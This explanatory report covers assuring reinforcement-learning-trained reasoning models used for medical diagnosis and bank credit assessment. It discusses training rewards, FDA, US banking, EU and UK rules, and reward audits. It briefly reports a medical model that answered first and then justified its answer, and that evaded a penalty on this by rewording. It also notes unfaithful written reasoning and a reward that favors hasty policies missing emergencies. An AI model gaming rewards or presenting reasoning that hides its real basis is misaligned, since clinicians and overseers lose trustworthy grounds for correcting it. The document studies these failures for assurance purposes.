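# Assuring AI reasoning models that advise on medical diagnosis and financial risk

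## How these models are trained and what assurance means

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule rewards some attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. The method first worked well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Clinicians and bank staff now use language models for less easily checked questions, such as what is causing a patient's chest pain or how likely a small firm is to repay a loan. In such cases the evidence is incomplete, experts may disagree, and it may take months to learn the right answer.

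A hospital, bank or regulator needs grounds for deciding whether to rely on such a system. Assurance is the work of producing those grounds and checking whether they are sound. It starts with the training, because how a developer rewarded a model affects how reliable its answers are.

### Training with verifiable rewards

The method's full name is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Until then, developers had mostly scored answers with a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. RLVR replaces that network with a verifier. In the simplest case, the verifier is a short program that compares the model's answer with a known solution and gives a fixed reward if they match and none otherwise.

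In each round of training, the model answers one question several times. The answers differ because the model picks each word with some randomness. The verifier scores each answer, and the training program compares each score with the group's average. The program then slightly changes the model's internal weights to make the words in above-average answers more probable and the words in below-average answers less probable.

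A common formula for the comparison comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where it forms part of an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The numerator measures how far the answer's reward is above or below the group's mean. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, puts easy and hard questions on the same scale. Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model answers four times, once correctly. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433.

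| Sampled answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 384 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The program raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the other three, and the four advantages sum to zero. Rarer correct answers are reinforced more strongly. One correct answer among sixteen, for example, would have an advantage of +3.87. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) attributes this weakness to questions that are too easy or too hard. The full GRPO objective also limits how much the probabilities can change in one update and adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy.

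The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions and 16 sampled answers per question. Fixed rules checked whether the answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in the required format. The company gave the model no examples of good reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its written reasoning (the intermediate steps before the answer) grew longer and began to include checks on its own work.

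DeepSeek-AI placed no constraint on the content of that reasoning. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, and the formula gives every word of a response the same advantage, so training reinforces a poor step on the way to a correct result as much as a good one. A process reward instead scores the individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* tested both in mathematics and reported better results with process rewards.

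### From mathematics to medical examinations

*MED-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to apply the method to medicine. The team, at Microsoft Research, trained a small general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters on 10,178 multiple-choice questions from medical board examinations. The reward was 1 for the correct option letter, 0 for a wrong letter, and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. Instead of GRPO, the team used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which trains a second model to estimate the expected reward rather than using a group average.

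On 1,273 unseen questions from the same source, the model did about as well as a copy that the team trained to reproduce the correct answer letter. On 818 health questions from a different test, it did about 8 percentage points better than the copy. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that reasoning learned through reward carries over to unfamiliar questions. They may be right, but the copy answered without reasoning, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of writing anything out before answering.

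For part of the training, the model began its reasoning with the answer and then justified it. When the researchers penalized this, the model kept doing it with different wording. They saw none of the self-checking that had appeared in mathematics.

In one of the training questions, the question writer has already decided what to ask the patient, what to examine and which treatments to consider, so the candidate does not have to. The patient is a 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, who has had burning on urination for a day. The question gives her temperature, blood pressure, pulse and oxygen saturation, and notes that she has no tenderness over the kidneys. It then lists six options, of which the antibiotic nitrofurantoin is correct. Zhang and colleagues themselves call multiple-choice questions a synthetic setting that does not represent the complexity of practical medical tasks.

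Medical training has since moved beyond checking option letters. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes one verifier that scores answers against detailed criteria, including adherence to clinical guidelines, and another that checks individual claims against authoritative sources. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had three language models propose marking criteria for each question and a fourth keep only those that all three supported. In finance, the original method still applies wherever a rule can determine the answer, as with a debt ratio calculated from a company's accounts.

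Newer medical verifiers that use a language model to mark answers have a wider reach, but their rewards can't be verified the way a multiplication can. DeepSeek-AI warned that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. For tasks without a reliable signal, it relied on human-written examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

### Why a diagnosis or a credit judgement is harder to check

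Two invented systems serve as examples here. An urgent-care clinic uses a diagnostic aid for patients with abdominal or chest pain. Staff enter the history, examination findings and any test results, and the aid proposes a diagnosis and a next step, such as a further test, a transfer to hospital or discharge with advice. A bank uses an assistant that reads a small firm's loan application, accounts and bank statements, and drafts a risk assessment for a credit officer. Both are decision support, meaning software that advises a person who remains responsible for the decision.

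A program can check an answer to 17 × 24 immediately and fully, because the answer depends on nothing outside the question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual look-up and games as fields that allow this sort of check. Some of the two systems' output can be checked in the same way. For example, a program can confirm that a blood result quoted by the diagnostic aid is in the patient's record, or that the debt figure in the loan draft matches the accounts. The diagnosis and the risk judgement are harder to check.

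Much of the difficulty lies in the evidence. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a medical system has only indirect and incomplete signs of the patient's condition. For example, blood markers of a heart attack can still be normal soon after the pain begins. The best advice may then be to repeat the test in a few hours, but a verifier that checks only the final diagnosis would give that advice no credit, while rewarding a lucky guess. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) makes the related point that a model can reach the correct answer by a procedure that would fail if the case changed.

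Evaluators must also choose a reference standard, the usual term for what they score answers against. It might be a confirmed diagnosis, the judgement of an expert panel or a later default, and each defines a correct answer somewhat differently. Experts may also disagree. Two experienced credit officers may grade the same firm differently because one gives more weight to the owner's record and the other to a thin cash reserve. *ConRub-Med* notes that open medical answers can be partly correct, incomplete, or sound apart from one dangerous error. A single mark of 1 or 0 does not fit such answers.

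Outcomes are of limited use for checking the model's assessments. A borrower may take a year or more to default, and the bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Even a known outcome is weak evidence of whether a single judgement was sound. If the loan assistant puts the chance of default at 5% for each of 100 similar firms, about five should default even if every estimate is correct. Only the record over many loans can show whether 5% was right. A training program that marked those five assessments wrong would penalize the model for chance results.

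### Where such systems are in use

By the end of 2026, hospitals and banks are using systems of this kind, though mostly in narrower roles than the two invented ones. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for hospitals and other care organizations, in January and built it on its GPT-5 models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*. On September 1 OpenAI added a connection to Epic, an electronic health record system (OpenAI, *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*, 2026). Clinicians can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit or which recent results to review, and get a summary with references to the chart. UCSF Health is a pilot partner, and the launch partners include HCA Healthcare and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center.

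The connection is read-only, so it cannot place orders or alter the record. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* states that clinicians remain responsible for reviewing the underlying record and making care decisions.

OpenAI reports that physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe, across 4,363 ratings and 27 clinical uses, so about 39 ratings did not judge the response safe. The uses it names are pre-visit review, clinical timelines, medication review and handoff summaries, so the figure is little evidence of how well the product would propose a diagnosis. OpenAI did not disclose in its announcement how it trained the model. It refers to physician feedback and to "dedicated training and evaluation for healthcare", so a hospital cannot tell what the reward checked, or whether the medical training used verifiable rewards.

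BMO, a Canadian bank, has an assistant similar to the invented one. BMO's *Aura* (2026) describes a generative AI tool that draws on the bank's internal systems and drafts commentary for key sections of commercial credit submissions, which underwriters used to write by hand. The tool has moved from targeted testing into selected underwriting workflows. Underwriters review and refine the drafts and remain accountable for the credit decision. BMO does not name the underlying model or say how it was trained, so outsiders cannot establish whether Aura is a reasoning model in the strict sense.

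First Internet Bank of Indiana uses AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to review the compliance of applications for US government-backed small-business loans. The bank cut review time by 87%, from between eight and ten hours to under one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). BMO has published a target of cutting underwriting time by roughly half by fiscal 2028. Speed is useful and easy to measure, but it is not evidence that the assessments are sound. Safeguards may also be lagging, since many banks that use AI to rate borrowers and write loan memos have not revised their internal rules to match, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026).

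### Assurance, verification and validation

People use these three words loosely, and "verification" has the added awkwardness of belonging both to model training and to engineering.

Verification means checking something against a stated requirement. In training, a single answer is checked against an answer key, whereas a finished system is checked against its specification. The clinic might specify that its diagnostic aid must always propose a next step and must never quote a test result that is not in the record. Testers can check both requirements without knowing whether the aid's diagnoses are right.

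Validation means gathering evidence that the system performs well enough for its intended users, cases and decisions. For the aid, this would involve testing it on cases like those that come to the clinic, with the information staff have in the first hour, and deciding beforehand how many missed heart attacks would be too many. For the loan assistant, it would involve testing on firms of the size and type the bank lends to. A system can pass verification and fail validation. For example, loan drafts may contain every required heading and quote every figure correctly, yet regularly understate the risk of firms that depend on a single customer.

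Assurance covers both, as well as who reviews the model's output, what happens when that output is wrong, and how anyone would notice if the model's performance declined. It produces a justified judgement about whether the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The people responsible can set out this judgement in an assurance case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence.

A high training score supports that judgement less than it may seem to, because it shows only that the model's answers satisfied a verifier on the training questions. The clinic still has to find out whether those questions resembled its patients' cases and whether the verifier checked anything that matters to clinicians. If the vendor has not disclosed how the model was trained, the clinic cannot learn either from documents, and its case must rely more on its own tests.

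## Stating the intended use and finding which rules apply

Before anyone can test a system properly, the clinic or bank has to write down the system's intended use, meaning who uses it, on which cases, for which decision and with what authority. Evaluators choose test cases to match this statement, and it largely determines which laws apply. "Assists clinicians with diagnosis" is too vague for either purpose, because it covers both a nurse looking at a rash and a physician deciding whether a patient with chest pain can go home.

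### Writing the statement

Medical and banking regulators suggest much the same contents for a statement of intended use. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that vendors state the software's purpose, its intended professional users and patients, and the information it needs. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes suggestions from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. Under these suggestions, a bank may record what a system is designed to do and not to do, who or what may start it, which data it may access, what actions it could take, and when a person must review or suspend it.

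For the two invented systems, a first version might read as follows.

| | Diagnostic aid | Loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Licensed clinicians at the urgent-care clinic | Credit officers in the small-business team |
| Cases | Adults who arrive with chest or abdominal pain | Loan requests up to $500,000 from firms with two years of accounts |
| Exclusions | Children, pregnant patients, injuries | Start-ups, property developers, firms in insolvency |
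| Information | History, examination findings, test results and written reports in the record | Application, accounts, bank statements |
| Output | One proposed diagnosis and one next step | A draft risk assessment that cites a document for each figure |
| Decision | Further test, transfer to hospital, or discharge | Approve, decline, or change the terms |
| Authority | Advises only; cannot order tests or arrange a transfer | Advises only; cannot set the risk grade or write to the applicant |
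| Deferral | Gives no recommendation if vital signs are missing | Gives no assessment if the accounts and bank statements disagree |

Each entry should be specific enough to check. "Adults with chest or abdominal pain" lets an evaluator draw a sample from last year's visits, and "two years of accounts" lets a program reject an application before it reaches the model. The clinic also needs another way to handle patients it excludes, such as pregnant patients with abdominal pain.

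The statement must also describe how staff will actually use the aid. If unlicensed assistants read its output and act on it before a clinician arrives, the entry for users is wrong, and that error could change the aid's legal status under US law.

### Placing a system by authority and consequence

The entry for authority deserves the most thought, because vendors can add powers to a product one at a time. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposes five levels of autonomy for clinical AI. The level names below come from the article, and the examples apply them to the clinic and, by extension, to the bank.

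| Level | Clinic example | Bank example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Displays the guideline on chest pain | Displays the lending policy |
| A1, advisory decision support | Proposes a transfer to hospital | Drafts a risk assessment |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares a transfer order that a physician must release | Prepares a refusal letter that an officer must release |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Orders a repeat blood test by itself, within set limits | Refuses applications by itself below a set score |
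| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages a patient's treatment over weeks and revises the plan | Manages credit limits across many borrowers and revises its approach |

Two boundaries between levels matter most. A system moves from A1 to A2 when it prepares an action that can be carried out, and a person must then give explicit, informed authorization in each case. It moves from A2 to A3 when it can act without getting that authorization at the time. Liu and Liu assign a level to each pairing of a task and an action, so one product can be at several levels at once. They regard greater autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level.

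Both invented systems are at A1, but a routine software update could change that. If the vendor added a button that filled in the hospital transfer form, that function would be at A2, and the clinic would need to revise its statement and its tests.

A system's level can understate its effect in practice. An officer who releases forty prepared letters in ten minutes has authorized each one, but hardly in an informed way, so a system nominally at A2 can operate much like one at A3. Similarly, A1 advice that clinicians almost always follow has more influence than the word "advisory" suggests. Liu and Liu include influence in a system's description but do not use it to set the level. They also say that independent researchers still need to test whether different people would classify the same system the same way.

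A system's authority is also separate from the harm its errors could cause. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* sorts systems by that harm, from R0 for administrative tasks to R3 for direct interventions and time-sensitive actions. Clinical decision support is normally R2, since an error may influence diagnosis or treatment even when a clinician signs off. The diagnostic aid fits R2 when a patient has had mild stomach pain for a month. It belongs in R3 when a patient may be having a heart attack, although its authority is still A1. The clinic should base its testing on the more serious case.

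### The US exemption for clinical decision support

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the result as two groups, "device" software that FDA regulates and "non-device" software that it does not. To be in the exempt group, software must meet all four of these criteria:

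1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
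4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

FDA issued revised guidance on these criteria on January 6, 2026, without seeking public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, called this unusual for changes of this extent. FDA replaced that version with a slightly corrected one on January 29. The guidance gives FDA's current thinking and is not binding, so a vendor may take another approach that satisfies the statute.

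The limit on images and signals affects which inputs the aid can use. FDA treats a clinician's written report of an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) as medical information, but software that analyzes the recorded trace is a device. Repeated blood tests are less clear. A single laboratory result is medical information, but software that analyzes a series of readings of troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart attack is a device, because FDA counts the series as a pattern. Yet FDA accepts as non-device software a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests options for fluids. The agency acknowledges that such cases fall on a continuum. An aid that compares two troponin results taken three hours apart is somewhere along it, so the vendor would be wise to ask FDA.

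Which rules apply also depends on who uses the software. FDA defines a health care professional as someone licensed, registered or certified to give care, which includes nurses, physician assistants and technologists. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers is a device.

#### What changed for single recommendations

The hypothetical diagnostic aid proposes one diagnosis. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* says the new guidance permits single recommendations more explicitly than the 2022 version did. FDA's own wording is narrower. Software that gives a specific diagnostic or treatment output, instead of options, still fails the requirement to support or provide recommendations. FDA says only that it does not intend to enforce device rules where "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other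 criteria. The vendor of such a product therefore relies on FDA choosing not to enforce the rules, and FDA could reverse that choice without any change in the law.

One of FDA's examples closely resembles the aid. The software in that example uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to offer several possible diagnoses, or a single one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". A professional reviews, revises and finalizes the output. To fit this example, the aid would have to show a single diagnosis only when the alternatives were highly improbable. That depends on calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A model whose stated confidence is often too high would present one diagnosis where FDA's policy calls for several.

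Training may make this harder, because an outcome reward reinforces committing to one diagnosis even when the evidence supports three. The vendor can instruct the model to give a ranked list, but should then test the whole list, since the second and third entries did not affect the reward during training.

#### Urgent decisions

In the same guidance, FDA lists software that remains a device even though it uses only permitted kinds of information. One program reads ECG reports and heart-enzyme results from the record to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. Another uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should move to a major center. A third detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alert. In each case, FDA reasons partly that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice.

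The 2022 guidance placed this limit under the criterion on recommendations, and FDA has now moved it to the criterion on independent review. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA's overall approach has not changed, and the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

Even without a definition, the invented aid is a device when used for chest pain, because it would do much the same job as the heart-attack software in FDA's example. Its vendor would normally need clearance or approval before selling it. Abdominal pain is less clear, since the cause may be constipation or a ruptured artery, and nobody knows which when the patient arrives. A vendor could try to split the product and keep only non-urgent abdominal complaints outside device regulation. But the clinic would then have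 to sort urgent from non-urgent patients before using the aid, and much of the aid's value lies in helping with that sorting.

### Why independent review is hard with a reasoning model

Even when the professional has plenty of time, a reasoning model may fail the criterion on independent review. FDA recommends that vendors tell professionals in plain language how the software was developed and validated, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected inputs, and the professional should be able to understand how the software's logic applied to that patient. FDA does not rule out AI, and names "AI/ML techniques" among the approaches a vendor might summarize.

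In one FDA example, software suggests follow-up options after an annual mammogram. The use is not urgent, and the vendor trained the software on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and reports a summary of its performance. FDA still classes it as a device because the vendor does not adequately disclose which inputs the software considers, gives too little detail on whether the development and validation data were independent, and does not show which variables most influenced a recommendation.

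Many products built on reasoning models would have the same defects. The aid's vendor may license the model from another developer and know as little about its training data and reward as a hospital that buys OpenAI's health care product. Such a vendor can describe its own tests, but only part of the development that FDA asks about.

A reasoning model writes out its steps in ordinary language, but these may not show the logic behind its answer, because the model may have reached the answer another way. The medical model that Zhang and colleagues trained, for example, for a time gave its answer first and justified it afterwards. A clinician who reads such text is reviewing an argument for the diagnosis, which may leave out whatever decided it. A second run on the same patient may also give different reasons. The text can also be long, while FDA wants vendors to avoid information overload and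 put the most relevant information first.

One reasonable reply is that the statute requires a professional to be able to review the *basis for the recommendation*, and people routinely check one another's conclusions without access to one another's thoughts. An aid could list the findings for and against each diagnosis, link each finding to the record, cite the guideline and its date, and name the tests still missing. A clinician could then judge the recommendation without knowing how the model reached it. This is probably the most promising design under the current guidance. Its weakness is that the aid may leave out something important, such as a recent operation, and a clinician who checks every finding on the screen may still not notice.

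FDA connects the criterion to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, and notes that people may also fail to act because the system did not prompt them. It suggests that some developers may need usability tests to show that their design permits independent review. For a reasoning model, a useful test would include cases where the displayed argument is fluent but the recommendation is wrong.

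### US guidance on bank models

Banks worked under model guidance long before they used language models. On April 17, 2026, three US agencies, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued its version as SR 26-2 (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The OCC (2026) issued its version as Bulletin 2026-13 and at the same time withdrew several older documents, including its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models.

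The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They divide validation into three parts.

Reviewers assess *conceptual soundness* by examining the modeling choices, assumptions and data behind the design, and the tests that developers ran. When reviewing the theory is not practical, the agencies accept other evidence, such as comparison with other models. For the loan assistant, reviewers would ask why a model trained largely on mathematics and code should be able to weigh a firm's dependence on one customer.

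*Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what later happened. For an estimate of default risk, the bank groups past loans by predicted risk and counts the defaults in each group. The bank can't do this with a prose draft that only calls a firm "moderately exposed", so if it wants outcomes analysis, the assistant or the officer must also record a grade or a probability.

*Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. A vendor may also change its language model, perhaps without much notice.

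All of this calls for "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to have the model changed. A junior analyst who reports to the head of small-business lending may find a serious fault in the loan assistant and still be unable to delay its launch.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that validation generally comes before first use. They allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. In those cases they look for closer attention to the model's limitations, disclosure of those limitations to the people concerned, and controls such as limits on use. Their principles also cover vendors' products, even when a vendor withholds code or data.

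#### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance in SR 26-2 is not binding. It states that failure to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They generally exclude smaller banks, unless those banks have unusually prevalent or complex models or activities beyond traditional community banking.

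In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the scope because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI produces new text or other content, as the loan assistant does. Even without the footnote, the bank could argue that a drafted assessment is not a quantitative estimate. Oddly, a conventional statistical score that predicts default is therefore in scope, but the language model that interprets the score for the credit officer is not.

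The footnote still leaves banks responsible for deciding what governance and controls such tools need. Stanley (2026) likewise argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still face the risks, even though regulators have signaled that rapid progress makes definitive guidance impractical. Lenders also still have their other duties, such as giving reasons to borrowers they refuse.

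The agencies planned to follow the April guidance with a separate request for information on AI models, but they do not appear to have published one by early December 2026. Supervisors have instead been asking individual banks about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June, citing Reuters, that such questions had become part of routine examinations.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

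On November 4, 2026, the OCC filled part of the gap for its own staff with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is misleading because the agency, following an executive order, uses "super intelligence" for what US law previously called artificial intelligence. The term therefore covers ordinary systems such as the loan assistant. Since Bulletin 2026-13 already covers other models, the OCC describes the new framework as more applicable to generative and agentic ones.

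The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the agency calls pillars.

| Pillar | What it covers | A question an examiner might ask about the loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may take | Does any written limit stop officers from using it for property developers? |
| Risk | The consequences if its output is unfit for purpose | What does the bank lose if drafts understate risk for a year? |
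| Control | Measures that prevent wrong or unsafe actions | Must an officer approve each draft before use? |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | Which executive owns it? |
| Resilience | How the bank detects failures, recovers and keeps working | Can officers still write assessments by hand if it fails? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | When did someone independent last test it? |

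The component on model risk management adapts familiar ideas to the new technology. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, validation and monitoring may vary with the possible consequences, the speed of change, how often the system gives different answers to the same input, and how much the bank relies on models that a vendor keeps updating. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.

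Under the OCC's illustrative method, a bank may sort uses into risk tiers by their potential consequences, how much agency it has transferred to the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent with power to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model "limited to internal drafting assistance". Morrison Foerster adds other factors, including whether a decision is reversible, how it affects customers and how well anyone can explain it.

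A bank should classify the loan assistant by the credit decision it informs, even though the assistant only writes drafts. The draft is the main document the loan officer has when deciding, and an officer short of time may approve it with few changes. This points to at least a middle tier, and to a higher one if records show that officers seldom alter the drafts.

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use its framework for examiners to assess themselves, and the framework sets no new expectations or enforceable standards. Examiners are to adapt their work to the importance of the AI use and, for community banks, to the bank's size, complexity and risk profile. Banks still have good reason to read the framework, because examiners may ask the questions in it.

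Examiners' power to act on a poor answer is less certain. In September, Sanneh (2026) reported in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* that the OCC and FDIC had finalized a rule that sets a higher threshold for formal supervisory criticism and leaves banks with more of the responsibility for managing risk.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own material the same month. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may choose to use. Like the OCC's framework, it is for inspecting banks that already use AI, not for approving AI before use. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress for more oversight, whereas federal agencies spent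 the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU, by contrast, sets binding duties for uses that its AI Act classes as high-risk. Providers of such systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, govern their training and test data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. They must also complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties to two dates.

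Credit scoring has the earlier date, December 2, 2027. Annex III of the Act lists it as a high-risk use, but only where a system evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning human beings. The entry therefore covers a loan to a sole trader but not a loan to a limited company. Many small-business loans are in between, because the owner personally guarantees the debt. If the loan assistant also assesses the owner's finances, the bank should probably treat the assistant as high-risk.

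The later date, August 2, 2028, applies to medical devices. An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk under the Act if device law requires an outside body to assess it. EU device law generally requires this for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a clinician can review. The diagnostic aid would therefore be high-risk. Its vendor still cannot wait until 2028 to test it, because device law already requires clinical evidence and a certificate before sale.

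UK practice differs most clearly from US practice in banking. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, sets out five principles for managing model risk, including independent validation. Its definition of a model covers those with qualitative outputs, which could include a drafted risk assessment, and it does not exempt generative AI. The statement applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, which excludes many smaller lenders.

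### Where no rule requires validation before use

The chest-pain function of the diagnostic aid has the strongest legal safeguard, because FDA would review the vendor's evidence before sale. But FDA does not require each clinic to test the product on its own patients. For several other versions of the two systems, the rules above leave validation before use up to the organization.

| System and setting | Why the closest rule does not require it |
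|---|---|
| Aid for non-urgent complaints that meets all four US criteria | It is not a device, so FDA does not review it before sale |
| Aid that gives a single recommendation where only one option is appropriate | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| General-purpose assistant, sold for summarizing charts, that clinicians ask for diagnoses | The vendor offers it for another use and tests it for that |
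| Loan assistant at a large US bank | SR 26-2 is not binding and excludes generative AI |
| Loan assistant at a US community bank | SR 26-2 generally excludes smaller banks as well |
| Loan assistant at any US bank that an examiner visits | The OCC and state documents guide the examiner and do not set conditions for use |
| Loan assistant for limited companies in the EU | The AI Act's credit-scoring entry covers only natural persons |

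The chart-summarizing assistant may be the most common example of a tool used beyond its intended purpose. A hospital buys it to help physicians prepare for visits, but a physician enters a patient's symptoms and asks for a diagnosis. No one has written an intended-use statement for diagnosis, so no one has tested the assistant's answers. The hospital can either block such requests or accept that they will happen and validate the assistant for them.

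In all these cases, an organization that wants validation has to require it of itself, and it can conveniently do so in the intended-use statement. The bank could state there that no officer may use the assistant on live applications until reviewers outside the lending team have tested it on past ones. For exceptions, it could adopt the terms of SR 26-2, which call for disclosure of a model's limitations and tighter controls if the model goes into use early. The statement should also name who can grant an exception, and this should not be someone whose lending targets depend on the launch.

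## Examining what the training reward checked

Once a clinic or bank has written down the intended use, it can ask whether the vendor trained the model for anything similar. Reinforcement learning makes a model better at whatever earned reward, which may differ from what the developer hoped to teach. A reward audit looks for such differences. It can show which shortcuts the training encouraged, and so which cases need the most rigorous testing, but it cannot show that a model is safe.

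### Five questions about the reward

An auditor needs to know which outputs the developer scored, on which cases, against what reference and with which verifier, and what received no reward. For the two invented systems, the auditor might ask the following questions.

| Question | Diagnostic aid | Loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Which outputs? | Only the final diagnosis, or also the tests it asked for? | Only the risk grade, or also the reasons and cited figures? |
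| What reference? | A confirmed diagnosis, an examination answer key, or one physician's decision? | A later default, or a past officer's grade? |
| Which verifier? | A program that matches text, or a language model that marks answers? | A program that recalculates ratios, or a language model that marks prose? |
| Which cases? | How many were emergencies, and how many had results missing? | Did they include failed firms and a recession? |
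| What earned nothing? | Proposing a repeat blood test before deciding? | Pointing out that a bank statement is missing? |

Useful behavior that earned nothing is easy to overlook, because it leaves no trace in the training score.

For the verifier, the auditor should ask how often it accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show mathematically why both rates matter. They combine them in a measure called Youden's index:

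$$J = \text{share of right answers accepted} - \text{share of wrong answers accepted}$$

If $J$ is above zero, training improves the model, and verifier errors only slow the improvement. At zero the model does not improve, and below zero it gets worse. Rad and colleagues confirmed this pattern by adding errors to the verifier while training a model to write Python code. They did not test it in medicine or finance.

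Suppose the aid's verifier accepts 90% of right diagnoses and 40% of wrong ones. $J$ is then 0.5, so training should help. But suppose that in emergencies it accepts 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, because it gives confident writing higher marks. $J$ is then −0.1 for emergencies, and training on those cases would do harm that the overall figure would not show. The vendor can check for this by having clinicians mark a sample from each risk group without seeing the verifier's marks. Even a good result would not rule out every problem, because the analysis in its simplest form assumes the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer, but a model may find one kind that it nearly always accepts.

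### How a hasty policy can earn more

A reward can favor bad practice even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Suppose 5% of training cases are emergencies. A correct action earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each question the model asks subtracts 0.05. A careful policy, or way of deciding what to do next, asks four questions and is always right. A hasty policy asks one question, treats every case as routine, and so misses every emergency.

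| Policy | Routine case (95%) | Emergency (5%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hasty | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 | 0.90 |

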